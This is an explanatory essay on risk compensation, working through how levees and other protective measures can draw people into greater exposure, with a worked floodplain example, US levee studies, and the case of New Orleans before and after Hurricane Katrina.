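# Risk compensation: when protection leads people to take on more danger

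## How protection changes exposure, and when harm rises

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when an activity becomes safer or seems safer. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely. A family may buy a house on low ground because a levee, an embankment that holds back a river, now protects it. Economists, injury researchers and flood specialists have argued about this tendency for decades because it affects how much good a safety measure does. People have raised the same concern about artificial intelligence, where better ways of controlling a system might lead its developer to release it sooner.

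A protective measure can, arithmetically, leave people less safe overall than they were without it. Whether it does so in a given place depends on how much danger the measure removes and how much new activity it attracts, so the terms must be defined precisely enough to quantify.

### Hazard, exposure and offset

A hazard is a dangerous event or process, such as black ice on a road, with its probability and strength. Exposure is whatever the hazard can reach. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a guide to disaster-planning terms, lists people, housing, infrastructure and other assets in hazard-prone areas. On the icy road, the exposure is the traffic. If nobody drives there, the hazard is unchanged but no one is harmed.

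Risk compensation is the hypothesis that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions, as James Hedlund described it in a lecture to a world conference on injury prevention. For example, a cyclist might put on a helmet and then ride faster. It is unclear whether cyclists do this. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which helmets made no difference to speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with them. It also cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) that found fewer injuries among helmet wearers and little sign of harmful side effects.

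*Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention pills, distinguishes risk compensation from disinhibition, the loss of self-restraint in, say, a drunk person who has stopped caring about danger. Someone who compensates still cares about danger, but accepts a certain level of perceived risk in return for something they want.

Offset is the share of a measure's expected benefit that changed behaviour cancels. It is partial below 100%, full at 100% and more than full above that. Face masks are an unusually well-measured everyday example. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023), Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues had experimenters stop more than 4,500 pedestrians in Paris and ask for directions from one metre away, with or without a mask. Pedestrians stood between 1 and 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore one. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 people, masks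 reduced the distance people kept by 12–18%, and those whose estimate of the infection risk did not change with the mask showed no credible change in distance. The researchers then modelled contagion using deliberately pessimistic values, with a mask that only halves the risk and people who move 15 centimetres closer because of it. The offset still stayed below 100%. The model's curve relating distance to infection is an assumption, so this result does not estimate the true offset.

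The same experiment bears on a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, which holds that people act to restore a preferred level of perceived risk. Taken literally, the theory implies that people who judge the danger correctly will offset all of the protection they gain. Aranguren and colleagues read their results as support for the theory because perceived risk drove the change in distance. But the laboratory participants rated the risk at the distances they had chosen and still put it 36–51% lower with the mask, so the change in distance offset only part of the mask's perceived protection.

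### Risk compensation and moral hazard

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an owner who declines to install expensive fire protection because the building is insured. Even a careful owner who doesn't want a fire may do this. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) explains that the insured person bears all the cost of taking care but receives only some of the benefit. Suppose a sprinkler system costs $300 a year and reduces the expected fire loss by $400. An uninsured owner gains $100 by installing it. If an insurer pays 80% of any loss, the owner saves only $80, and the sprinkler is no longer worth buying. Insurers respond by leaving part of the loss with the customer, through a deductible or a percentage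 share.

Moral hazard needs two parties with different interests (Lin, 2013), whereas risk compensation needs only one. A cyclist who rides faster because of wearing a helmet will suffer any broken bones personally, but may still find the faster ride worth the risk.

The distinction between moral hazard and risk compensation matters because objections to one are often aimed at the other. Adolph, in *Misapplying moral hazard*, accepts that generous flood insurance encourages people to build valuable houses where it floods, since the loss is financial and the insurer can repay it. He rejects the claim that seat belts work the same way, because no payment restores a dead or disabled driver. Lin similarly argues that moral hazard requires that people respond rationally to incentives, that they control how much care they take, and that money adequately compensates them for the loss. Bodily injury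 does not meet the last condition.

This seems right as an argument about moral hazard, but Adolph goes further and holds that modest reductions in the risk of death should not rationally lead people to take measurably more risk, particularly when they gain little by it. That argument is weaker, because a belt or a mask lowers the expected harm to the person using it with no insurer involved. The Paris pedestrians did respond to a lower risk to their own bodies, even though all they gained was standing a little closer. The size of such responses has to be measured. Lin reports that Hedlund's review found compensation in response to some safety measures but not others. The review named several factors that seem to make the difference, including how visible the measure is, how much it changes people's sense of the risk, and how much control they have over that risk.

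### The accounting

Risk analysts in different fields use much the same formula. Kron (2014), in *Flood Risk a Global Problem*, writing from the reinsurer Munich Re, defines flood risk as hazard × values at risk × vulnerability. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, breaks down the expected number of people injured on the roads into exposure × accidents per unit of exposure × injured per accident. In common terms:

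total harm = probability of the event × exposure × loss per unit exposed

Total harm is the average loss per year if the years could repeat many times. The formula is a simplification because floods vary in size. Kron notes that the full calculation adds up the losses from every possible event, each weighted by its probability.

If a protective measure divides the probability by some number r and nothing else changes, total harm falls to 1/r of its old level. Total harm rises only if exposure multiplied by loss per unit grows more than r-fold. An invented example shows how demanding this break-even condition can be.

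A thousand homes stand on a floodplain with a 2% chance of flooding each year. A flood would do $100,000 of damage to each home, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 × $100,000, or $2 million a year. A levee cuts the yearly chance to 0.5%, so r is 4. Because the land now seems safe, builders put up more homes.

| Situation | Expected loss per home, per year | Total expected loss, per year | Loss in a flood that gets through | Offset |
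|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee, 1,000 homes | $2,000 | $2 million | $100 million | – |
| Levee, 1,000 homes | $500 | $0.5 million | $100 million | 0% |
| Levee, 1,500 homes | $500 | $0.75 million | $150 million | 17% |
| Levee, 4,000 homes | $500 | $2 million | $400 million | 100% |
| Levee, 5,000 homes | $500 | $2.5 million | $500 million | 133% |

With 1,500 homes, the levee still prevents most of the expected loss. Without the 500 new homes, it would have reduced that loss by $1.5 million a year. The new homes cancel $0.25 million of that reduction, or one sixth. The expected loss exceeds its level before the levee only when there are more than 4,000 homes.

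Raising the value of each home and its contents matters as much as adding homes. If owners behind the levee build larger houses and fill them with more belongings, so that a flood costs $200,000 a home, the break-even point drops to 2,000 homes.

Extra exposure can cancel the benefit of weak protection much more easily. People respond to how safe they think they are, so if they trust a weak measure as much as a strong one, they take on just as much extra danger with less actual protection. If a poor levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood only from 2% to 1.6%, but buyers trust it as much as the good one, the same 1,500 homes now bring an expected loss of $2.4 million a year, which is more than before there was any levee.

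In most real cases, towns would have grown somewhat anyway, and only the growth that the protection caused belongs in the offset. If 300 of the 500 new homes would have been built without the levee, the right comparison is with 1,300 unprotected homes and an expected loss of $2.6 million. The levee's benefit is then larger and the offset only about 5%. Counting houses before and after the levee can't separate the two kinds of growth, so someone has to estimate how many homes would have been built without it. Nilsson remarks that researchers seldom investigate how road safety measures change the amount of traffic, which is the term in the formula where that kind of compensation would appear.

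### Four yardsticks

Whether the levee in the example "worked" depends on what one measures.

Risk per unit is the expected loss per house, per mile driven or per use. It falls from $2,000 to $500 a home and stays there no matter how many more homes are built. A family deciding whether to move in would naturally use this figure, but it is a poor guide to the total loss. Nilsson complains that analysts often calculate accident rates but leave out the exposure figures, so readers cannot see how much activity the rates are based on.

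Total harm is the expected loss summed over everyone exposed. Both the break-even condition and the measure of offset use this total.

Worst-case harm is the loss in the rare event that defeats the protection. It rose by half once there were 1,500 homes, when total harm was still far below its old level. Over thirty years the chance of at least one flood is about 45% without the levee and 14% with it, so most communities with such a levee would see no flood in that time, but a few would see a much larger disaster. PreventionWeb calls the risk from frequent, mild events extensive and the risk from rare, severe ones intensive. Protection combined with new building tends to turn extensive risk into intensive risk. This matters more when losses arrive together. A flood strikes every home behind a levee at once, which can ruin a town or an insurer that could have absorbed the same sum spread over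 decades. Car crashes mostly happen one at a time, so the yearly total captures most of what matters about their harm. Kron observes that insurers care most about models that estimate the loss from a whole event.

Welfare also counts what people gain from the extra activity, so more exposure can be worth its risk. A household might value living by the river at $1,500 a year more than living anywhere else. Without the levee, it would face an expected loss of $2,000 a year, so it stays away. With the levee, the expected loss is $500, so it gains $1,000 a year by moving in. If all 4,000 newcomers in the table's last row are like this, total harm rises by $0.5 million a year, but the newcomers gain $6 million a year from living by the river. Although their losses more than offset the levee's protection, people are better off by $5.5 million a year, less the cost of the levee. Reynolds, in *A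 Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard*, similarly argues that cutting back on one precaution because another has become available could bring net benefits. Jebari and colleagues make a more cautious point about climate policy, that finding people will respond to a measure by taking more risk does not settle whether to adopt it, partly because governments can add a second measure to manage the response.

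The favourable result holds only if the newcomers know the risk and bear it themselves, and these conditions often fail. If disaster relief will repay 90% of its losses, a household that gains only $100 a year from living by the river will still move in, because its own share of the expected $500 annual loss is $50. Taxpayers bear the other $450, so the move leaves society $400 a year worse off. This is an example of moral hazard. The calculation also puts a money value on every loss, which is easier to accept for property than for lives.

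### Three ways protection can backfire

The most familiar way protection can raise exposure, or the loss per unit of exposure, is by leading people to build, drive, or otherwise do more of the dangerous thing. One example is the levee effect, in which development grows behind flood defences. People also debate whether safer cars lead to faster driving, whether HIV prevention pills change the sexual behaviour of those who take them, and whether better safeguards lead to earlier release of AI systems.

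A safety measure can also protect its users while shifting danger to people who never had the protection and did not choose the extra risk. Lin cites Glenn Blomquist's 1988 book on traffic regulation, which concluded that car safety rules protected motorists, though less than predicted, and made the roads more dangerous for people outside the cars. Sam Peltzman had raised the same possibility in his 1975 study of such rules. When taxpayers cover the cost of defending or rebuilding houses in fire-prone areas, the loss shifted to others is financial, which is moral hazard in the strict sense. Counting only the protected group would miss the harm in both cases.

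Finally, protection can make the hazard itself worse. When firefighters put out every small fire in a dry forest, dead wood and undergrowth build up and fuel a later one. This is not risk compensation, because it can happen without anyone taking more risk, though the result can look similar. In the invented floodplain, the equivalent would be a levee that made the floods that got past it more violent. With the original 1,000 homes and no new building, total harm would exceed its old level once such a flood cost more than $400,000 a home.

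Wildfire losses are hard to interpret because fuel may build up in the same decades in which people move to the forest's edge, and the rising cost of burned houses does not show how much each contributed. The remedies also differ, since limits on building do not reduce the fuel and controlled burning of undergrowth does not stop people from building more houses.

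## Levees and building on American floodplains

The geographer Gilbert White argued against relying on levees before the Army Corps of Engineers, the military agency that builds most large federal flood works, had built most of its levees. In the later 1930s, he worked on the staff of New Deal planning committees in Washington. He recalled in the Corps' oral history *Water Resources People and Issues* that committee members tried and failed to get President Roosevelt to veto the flood control acts of 1936 and 1938. They objected to the 1938 act because it ended cost sharing for large reservoirs, and they expected that free projects would lead to many uneconomic ones.

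In 1945 the University of Chicago published Gilbert F. White's doctoral dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*. It covers zoning, relocation, flood-resistant buildings and emergency warnings as well as levees and reservoirs, and discusses whether national flood insurance would be practicable. According to a summary by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, its central argument is that flood works sometimes fail, and can increase the damage when unsuspecting people build on the land behind them. White's best-known line is that floods are acts of God but flood losses "are largely acts of man", as quoted in the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *Gilbert F. White, PhD*.

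White and five colleagues studied the subject again in 1958, using aerial photographs and counts of buildings. According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, they found that average yearly flood losses had kept rising at about the same rate since 1936, despite $4 billion spent on flood protection. Developers sometimes started building as soon as the government announced a project, before work on it had begun. White's group said the Corps was, against its own inclinations, one of the country's major real estate developers.

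Rising flood losses are weak evidence by themselves that levees encourage risky building, because the country was also growing and getting richer, and many of the losses fell in places with no levee. Understanding Society's *Flood plains and land use* (2019) quotes a history of American floods in which officials cited each round of losses to justify more flood works, and those works led to further losses. According to Fan (2025), levees now protect 21.3 million Americans and $2.85 trillion of property.

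### How a levee draws in building

The geographer Graham Tobin set out the usual account of the levee effect in 1995, after floods in the Midwest had broken or topped about 70% of the levees they reached. Longenecker (2019) quotes it at length in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*. Tobin's account is a chain of five steps, each of which can be stronger or weaker in a given place.

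A levee keeps out small and medium floods. Land behind a levee built for the "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of happening in any year, may stay dry for decades, but the chance of a larger flood within thirty years is still about 26%.

A levee makes the land behind it more valuable. Owners who could once only farm a field that flooded every few years can now sell it to home builders.

After a levee is built, new development follows. Some of it happens because people mistakenly believe the levee has ended flooding, but much of it is deliberate. Longenecker points out that the Corps' cost-benefit rules count protection of future development as a benefit, so a project can qualify for funding partly because people will build behind the levee. A "false sense of security" doesn't explain this part of the growth, because planners wanted houses there.

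Meanwhile, people prepare less for floods. Residents who have never seen one have little reason to raise their furnaces off the basement floor or keep flood insurance. Longenecker reports that between 2001 and 2009, American homeowners typically dropped flood insurance two to four years after first buying it.

Eventually a flood comes that is larger than the levee was designed to hold. Tobin argues that a levee overwhelmed by such a flood has not really malfunctioned, because every levee has a limit that its builders chose. The loss is larger than if the town had never spread onto the low ground.

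In 1995, after improvements to an upstream dam and the local levees, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) lifted building restrictions on about 98% of the mapped 100-year floodplain in Minot, a town on the Souris River in North Dakota. The *Minot Daily News* told readers to "Go ahead and build". In June 2011 the river rose above its 1881 record and over the levees, and the town lost nearly $1 billion. It is unclear how much of that loss the levees caused, because a record flood would also have done great damage to the town as it was before 1995.

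In 1962 the geographer Ian Burton used the term "levee effect" in a different sense from today's. He applied it to farmers who, having filled the protected land behind a levee, began to plant the unprotected strip between the levee and the river. This also increased their exposure, but on the river side of the levee.

### Three national studies

Three recent nationwide studies of the United States use different comparisons to try to separate the effect of levees from growth that would have happened anyway.

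Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, found that new levees raised the rate of housing development by more than 50%. They used difference-in-differences, taking the change in building after a levee went up and subtracting the change over the same period in areas without one. They fitted the model as a Poisson regression, which suits counts such as the number of new homes in a year. In a second analysis, they modelled how long land takes to be developed and found that the effect was still present decades later but shrank with time.

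The subtraction removes any permanent difference between leveed and other land, and any boom that affected both, but not a difference that would have appeared without the levee. Corps levees need a local sponsor and the approval of Congress, and a town that expects to grow has more reason to lobby for one. If the town would have grown anyway, the estimate wrongly includes that growth as an effect of the levee. Levees may also draw building away from other land. If a levee attracts ten houses that builders would otherwise have put up in the comparison area, the gap between the two areas widens by twenty, though the region gains no houses. Both problems would make 50% an overestimate of the net new building.

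Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, measured urban land instead of houses. They combined thousands of levee systems from a national database with about 70 years of yearly land-use maps. Individual counties gave noisy and contradictory curves, so they aligned all the levees by year of construction, added up the urban area across them, and compared how fast it grew before and after that year. After the levees were built, urban growth sped up by 62% on the leveed floodplains and by 29% in the surrounding counties.

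If urban growth on the floodplains would otherwise have changed as it did in their counties, the levees made it about 26% faster than it would have been (1.62 divided by 1.29), not 62% faster. That assumption is hard to check. Towns often use up their high ground first and turn to the floodplain later, in which case floodplain growth would have outpaced the county's with or without a levee. Ding and colleagues also found that urban growth slowed after the levee in some counties, and that the effect of levees was stronger in the central and western states. They acknowledge that they measured urban expansion, not the flood risk that comes with it.

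House prices provide evidence about the second step in Tobin's chain. Bradt and Aldy (2025), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, used repeat sales to compare the price of the same house before and after the Corps built a levee. Values rose by 3–4% in the protected areas. They fell by 1–5% in nearby areas, because levees push floodwater onto other land.

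A 3% rise in home prices may be enough to attract builders, because a levee does not change the cost of building a house and the gain therefore goes to the land. If land makes up a quarter of a home's price, a 3% rise in that price raises the value of the land by 12%.

Comparing repeat sales of the same house deals well with the problem that leveed neighbourhoods have different houses from other neighbourhoods. But prices reflect buyers' beliefs about flood risk, which may be wrong, and any savings from the lower insurance premiums that a levee can bring. The method also doesn't directly measure how many new homes were built. Bradt and Aldy's sale records begin in 1990, so they could study only levees that the Corps built after that year, long after its levee building peaked in the 1960s. The other two studies go back much further, and the older levees may have had a different effect.

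Home prices fell outside the levees because the same houses now stood in deeper floodwater, not because anyone there had taken more risk. In Bradt and Aldy's 2023 draft, which had somewhat lower estimates of the price changes, the levees added $862 million to the value of protected homes and took $631 million from the value of homes nearby. The losses equaled 73% of the gains, before counting any new houses. For 30% of the projects, some of the homes that lost value were in a different county from the one the levee protected, so the officials who sponsored the levee had little reason to consider them. The draft also found that most projects with known construction costs had cost more than they returned, although its accounting leaves out upkeep and wider effects on the regional economy.

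Floodplains can also fill with homes without levees. Lin, McDermott and Michaels studied the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of the United States, where builders before 1990 had tended to avoid low, flood-prone ground. Between 1990 and 2010, the number of homes on flood-prone ground grew about as fast as on safer ground, and faster within densely built areas. They doubt that moral hazard or ignorance of the risk alone can explain this, and argue that people accept the risk to live near a city. A levee beside a growing city will therefore often have new homes behind it that would have been built anyway.

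### Flood insurance and the fading of the effect

Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect weakened over time and reversed from the late 1970s, when development on leveed floodplains no longer outpaced development in their counties. They suggest that laws and regulations caused this, and the dates are consistent with that explanation. Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968 to discourage unwise building on floodplains and reduce the need for disaster relief, and in 1973 it required many owners in the mapped 100-year floodplain to buy the insurance. Towns that join the program must also regulate new construction there.

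This explanation has a problem, because the rules largely don't apply to land behind an accredited levee. After congressional hearings in 1973, the federal insurance administration agreed to take land off the hazard map if a levee protected it against the 100-year flood. Owners of that land don't have to buy flood insurance, and the federal building standards for floodplains don't apply. The rules may have slowed building on floodplains in general, and behind levees that fell short of the standard, but by themselves they should have made land behind accredited levees more attractive to developers.

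Officials noticed the incentive early. In 1977 the Corps advised that the 100-year standard did not give a high degree of protection. In 1980 the head of the insurance administration said that towns were building levees to exactly that height solely to get off the map. Longenecker recounts that the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, made the same criticism in 2013 and added that the practice opened land to development where no one had measured the risk of a catastrophic flood.

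Other changes happened at about the same time. Corps levee building peaked in the 1960s and then declined, so the later levees in the data are fewer and may protect different kinds of places. The best sites behind the older levees had already been built on. Federal policy was moving from holding back water toward buying out flood-prone homes, raising buildings and preserving open land. A nationwide before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes. Ostriker and Russo isolate the effect of the regulations better by comparing construction on either side of the regulated floodplain's boundary, before and after the rules took effect. They also stress that rules that reduce flood damage may not improve welfare, since keeping homes off a floodplain has costs in the housing market.

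The insurance programme has also had problems with moral hazard. Homes that predated the rules paid premiums about 60–65% below the level that would cover their risk. New homes did not qualify for this discount, so it did little to encourage new building, but it made staying in an old house that kept flooding cheaper. About 1% of policyholders have accounted for 25–30% of the losses. When Congress moved to phase out the discounts in 2012, some communities faced premium increases of 1,000% or more, and it backed down.

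Most households behind an accredited levee have no flood insurance. Only about a fifth of homeowners outside the mapped zone buy it. Those without it bear the risk of a rare flood themselves, apart from any disaster aid they receive. Requiring them to insure could reduce that burden and make them aware of the risk, but the National Research Council advised against it in 2013 because the existing requirement had not achieved wide coverage even where it applied.

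### Whether total harm rose

None of the three national studies estimates flood losses, but putting their results into the formula for total harm suggests that the extra building alone seldom cancels the protection of a strong levee.

The invented floodplain used earlier has 1,000 homes, a 2% yearly chance of a flood and $100,000 of damage per home. Suppose it would grow to 1,400 homes over thirty years without a levee. A levee that makes building 50% faster would bring it to 1,600. That is only 14% more homes, because the older homes and the ordinary growth don't depend on the levee. If the levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood to 0.5%, the expected loss in the thirtieth year is $0.8 million instead of $2.8 million. The extra homes offset about 5% of the levee's benefit.

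Even on land that starts out empty, building 50% faster produces at most one and a half times as many homes. Those homes would raise total harm above its level without the levee only if the levee cut the chance of a flood by less than a third. With the smaller effect that Ding and colleagues' figures imply, the cut would have to be less than about a fifth.

This calculation leaves out several things that could make matters worse. An average of 50% can include places where a levee led to far more building than that. Nicholas Pinter, a geologist at the University of California, Davis, gives the example of Natomas, a district of Sacramento. The authorities walled off a largely undeveloped floodplain there, and builders then put up billions of dollars' worth of property. In an interview in UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, Pinter called it a "field-of-dreams levee". If hardly anyone would have built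 in such a place without the levee, the number of homes could grow many times over, and the limit of one and a half does not apply.

Homes behind levees may also be more expensive, which would raise the loss per home in a flood. In one of Longenecker's comparisons for Sacramento County, homes built in 1973–1980 were worth about $42,000 more than homes built in 1955–1973 where levees protected them, and about $30,000 more elsewhere. But this is a simple comparison of two periods, and a new road or school could have caused the $12,000 difference as easily as a levee.

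Worst-case harm does rise. A flood that gets past the levee costs $160 million on the floodplain with 1,600 homes, compared with $140 million if growth had been ordinary.

Official figures for the damage that levees prevent can't settle the question. The Corps credits levees in the central United States with preventing around $110 billion of damage in the 2011 floods. Analysts usually calculate such figures by estimating what a flood would have done to existing buildings without the levee, but some of those buildings are there because of the levee. In the worst row of the earlier table, where the levee increases the number of homes from 1,000 to 5,000, this method gives a saving of $7.5 million a year, even though total harm rises by $0.5 million a year. Tobin had this problem in mind when he called the large claims for levee savings "somewhat fallacious".

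### Sny Island

*Modeling residual flood risk behind levees, Upper Mississippi River, USA* (Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues, 2016) is the most detailed study of a single place, the Sny Island levee district, which covers 459 square kilometres of mostly farmed land along the upper Mississippi. It simulates how water would move over the district in floods of several sizes, from those expected every other year to those expected every few centuries.

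They ran each flood with the levees standing, with no levees, and with the levees breaking in various places. An earlier conference paper, *Integrated Hydraulic and Economic Modeling of Flood Inundation and Levee Impacts* (Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues, 2014), describes the next step, which was to apply FEMA's damage model to a database of the individual buildings, utilities and crops in the floodplain. The yearly benefit of the levees is the damage without them minus the damage with them, with each size of flood weighted by its probability.

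The levees prevent at least $51.1 million of damage a year, mostly to farming and to a small group of low-lying properties. But they raise the expected loss for up to 31% of the homes and 22% of the commercial buildings. These buildings stand on slightly higher ground at the inland edge of the floodplain, which the river almost never reached before. Confining the river between levees raises the water level in a 100-year flood by 1.2 to 1.5 metres on average, and by more than 2 metres in places. When a levee breaks under that load, the water spreads inland at the new level and floods the buildings on this higher ground.

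The subtitle of the UC Davis article about the study, "Flood Risk Can Be Higher With Levees Than Without Them", is true of those buildings but not of the district as a whole. The negative benefits total $562,500 a year, about 1% of the damage the levees prevent.

The Sny Island levees reduced total harm by a wide margin, according to the study's figures, but those figures cover only the district. The same levees raise the water by up to 8 feet at Hannibal, Missouri, and the damage to neighbours comes on top of the losses inside the district. Pinter and colleagues also held the buildings and crops fixed in every run. The negative benefits they found therefore come only from higher water and sudden breaches, and would exist even if the levees had never led anyone to move in or plant anything. Holding crops fixed also leaves the $51.1 million open to Tobin's objection. If farmers would have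 grown less, or hardier crops, on land that still flooded, part of the damage that the levees "prevent" is damage to harvests that exist only because of them. The size of that part can't be determined from the study.

Pinter argues that a new levee makes sense where it protects people and buildings that are concentrated, valuable and already there. Downtown Sacramento meets this test, but Natomas did not when its levee was built. The test avoids most of the problem, mainly because it requires the people and buildings to be in place first. A levee around a town that has already filled its floodplain can attract little new building, so the damage it appears to prevent is close to the damage it actually prevents.

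### Why the size of the effect varies

Some counties in Ding and colleagues' data boomed after a levee was built, and others slowed down. Bhaduri, Pollack and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation*, used an agent-based model to investigate what might produce such differences. In this kind of computer simulation, many households each decide where to live according to set rules, and the pattern of settlement emerges from their choices. The researchers varied how households learn about flood risk, how much they fear it, how fast the population grows and how likely the levee is to fail. They then checked which of these inputs most changed the size of the levee effect.

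In a simplified setting, economic and engineering factors mattered most, particularly population growth and the chance of levee failure. When the researchers applied the model to a real stretch of coast, household behaviour, including risk aversion, became more important. Engineers can estimate the chance of failure by inspecting a levee, but it's much harder to predict how averse a town's future residents will be to flood risk. The model's households follow rules the researchers chose, so the results show what could drive the variation but don't measure the effect in any actual city. Still, they are a reason not to apply a national average such as 50% to a single project.

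Bradt and Aldy found suggestive evidence that home buyers learn from recent experience of floods how a levee affects flood risk. A levee that stops all the small floods also removes most of their chances to learn this.

### What the wider literature counts as evidence

*When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito, 2026) reviewed 56 case studies from 2001 to November 2025 on the levee effect or the "safe development paradox", a broader name for protection that ends up increasing risk. Of these, 69.6% reported conclusive evidence that the effect had occurred. Only three (5.4%) found it absent or reduced, which the review links to residents' preparedness, their awareness of the risk and existing policy.

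The reviewers themselves doubt that the count of thirty-nine studies against three is decisive. They found that 42.9% of the studies had looked at exposure alone, for example by mapping the growth of a town behind its levee. The share was 68.8% among papers from 2024 and 2025, so this approach is becoming more common, perhaps because satellite maps of urban land are now easy to obtain. Fusinato and colleagues argue that measuring such growth cannot confirm or refute the paradox, because it leaves out whether people have prepared, how they see the risk and how well they could cope with a flood.

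Their criticism is right, and the formula for total harm extends it. Even a careful study of exposure, preparedness and perception cannot show that risk increased unless it also estimates how much the levee reduced the chance of a flood and how much building would have happened without it. The reviewers accept three kinds of finding as evidence: more development in protected areas, less preparation with a false sense of safety, and greater damage in rare, extreme floods. A levee could produce all three and still lower the expected loss. The 69.6% therefore supports the claim that levees tend to change where and how people live and often raise worst-case harm, but it is much weaker evidence that people would have lost less overall without them.

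The choice of cases probably biases the count as well. Researchers tend to study levees after they fail memorably, as in New Orleans in 2005, and write few papers about a levee that has protected an old town for eighty years without incident. Longenecker, whose own thesis is critical of levees, acknowledges a possible publication bias towards work that presents flood-control structures as harmful.

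## Flood defences in New Orleans, Bangladesh and Japan

Writers on the levee effect cite New Orleans more than any other city, and part of their account can be checked against the planning documents for its federal levees. The city lies between the Mississippi and Lake Pontchartrain, a shallow tidal lake connected to the Gulf of Mexico. The oldest districts stand on higher ground built up by the river along its banks, and the land slopes down from there to the lake. Kates, Colten and colleagues (2007), in *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina*, count 27 major river floods and hurricane disasters in 288 years, or about one every eleven years. After each one the city rebuilt, often with higher levees and on more land. Engineers usually designed the new levees to withstand the last storm, so a stronger one could still flood the city.

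### From Betsy to Katrina

In September 1965 Hurricane Betsy flooded the eastern side of New Orleans. It destroyed 27,000 houses and displaced more than 300,000 people. Congress authorised a federal hurricane protection project the same year, but the Army Corps of Engineers had finished its survey for the project in 1962, and the Secretary of the Army had sent the plan to Congress two months before Betsy.

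The plan combined levees and floodwalls around the built-up areas with gates at the lake's eastern outlets that would close to keep out storm surges. The planners designed it for a "standard project hurricane", the most severe storm they considered characteristic of the region, and expected a storm of that severity about once in 200 years.

The work went slowly. In 1976, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the project in *Cost, Schedule, And Performance Problems Of The Lake Pontchartrain And Vicinity, Louisiana*. The estimated cost had risen from $85 million in 1965 to $352 million, with about two-thirds of the increase due to inflation, and the expected completion date had slipped from 1978 to 1991. Local groups opposed the gates, and the Corps eventually chose higher levees along the lake instead. In early 2005, according to GAO's *Army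 Corps of Engineers*, the project was still ten years from completion.

Meanwhile, the suburbs spread. Kates and colleagues report that the project doubled the protected area, and that families with money moved to new housing there while poorer residents stayed in the older city, generally in its low-lying parts. The city's population fell from about 627,000 in 1960 to 437,000 just before Katrina, and by then half the population lived below sea level.

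Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans on 29 August 2005. Floodwalls failed along three canals, and water covered about 80% of the city, up to five metres deep in places. An estimated 1,570 Louisianans died, most of them from New Orleans. Kates and colleagues put the city's monetary loss at $40–50 billion, of which $20–22 billion was direct property damage and most of the rest was emergency assistance. Four months later, only 37% of the residents were living in the city.

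Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, attributes losses on the scale of Katrina's to two paradoxes. The first is the "safe development paradox", in which the federal government greatly increased the potential for a catastrophe by trying to make a dangerous area safer. The second is the "local government paradox", in which city officials do too little to limit building in dangerous places, although their own citizens suffer most in a disaster. The first paradox concerns worst-case harm, so it can hold even if the levees lowered the average yearly loss.

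Worst-case damage grew greatly. Before the project, the Corps estimated that a standard project hurricane would cause $475 million in damage in the area, or roughly $3 billion in 2005 prices. Katrina caused about seven times as much direct damage in the city alone. But Katrina was a different storm, Louisiana officials had already called the $475 million estimate far too low, and Americans everywhere owned more in 2005 than in 1962.

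Bad engineering also contributed. On most of the Louisiana coast the surge flowed over the tops of the levees, as in Tobin's account of the levee effect. But the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting New Orleans* identifies floodwall breaches as the major cause of flooding in many downtown areas, and the walls on two of the canals gave way before the water reached their tops. The decision to abandon the gates was probably not to blame, since GAO reported shortly after the storm that Corps staff thought the original design would have allowed worse flooding.

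A city with 200-year protection would still have an 18% chance of at least one flood beyond the design within forty years, so Katrina alone does not prove that the planners misjudged the odds. The early wall failures do show that the protection was weaker than its design. People had built as if the levees were strong, and extra exposure can most easily cancel the benefit of protection when the protection is weaker than people assume. No one has estimated the average yearly loss that New Orleans would have had without the project, so it is unknown whether total harm rose.

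### How much of the benefit came from new development

Kates and colleagues write that the Corps used the expected benefits of new development to justify the project. The Corps' own calculations, in *Interim Survey Report, Lake Pontchartrain, Louisiana and Vicinity* (1962), support this, with a complication. They give the flood damage the project would prevent in an average year, first for existing buildings and then with expected growth.

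| Area | Damage prevented per year, existing buildings | Damage prevented per year, with expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| Citrus (eastern New Orleans) | $4.5 million | $22.1 million |
| New Orleans East | $0 | $11.5 million |
| Jefferson Parish | $2.2 million | $10.2 million |
| Older New Orleans | $2.7 million | $3.0 million |
| Chalmette | $1.2 million | $4.8 million |
| Other areas | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
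| Total | $10.8 million | $52.4 million |

Existing buildings account for 21% of the damage prevented and future buildings for 79%, the same split that GAO reported in 1976. In New Orleans East, all of the benefit came from protecting buildings that did not yet exist.

The Corps, however, did not expect the levees to cause this growth. Its planners projected that people would build on essentially all the available land within fifty years with or without the project. They expected the project to open new land to builders in only two places, St. Charles Parish and the marsh outside the existing Chalmette levee. They counted the rise in land values there as a benefit of $729,000 a year, or 1.4% of the total.

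By assuming that growth was inevitable, the Corps could count as prevented about $42 million a year of damage to suburbs that had not yet been built. If the levees caused the suburbs to be built, Tobin's objection to official figures for levee savings applies, and the Corps should have counted only what residents gain from living there.

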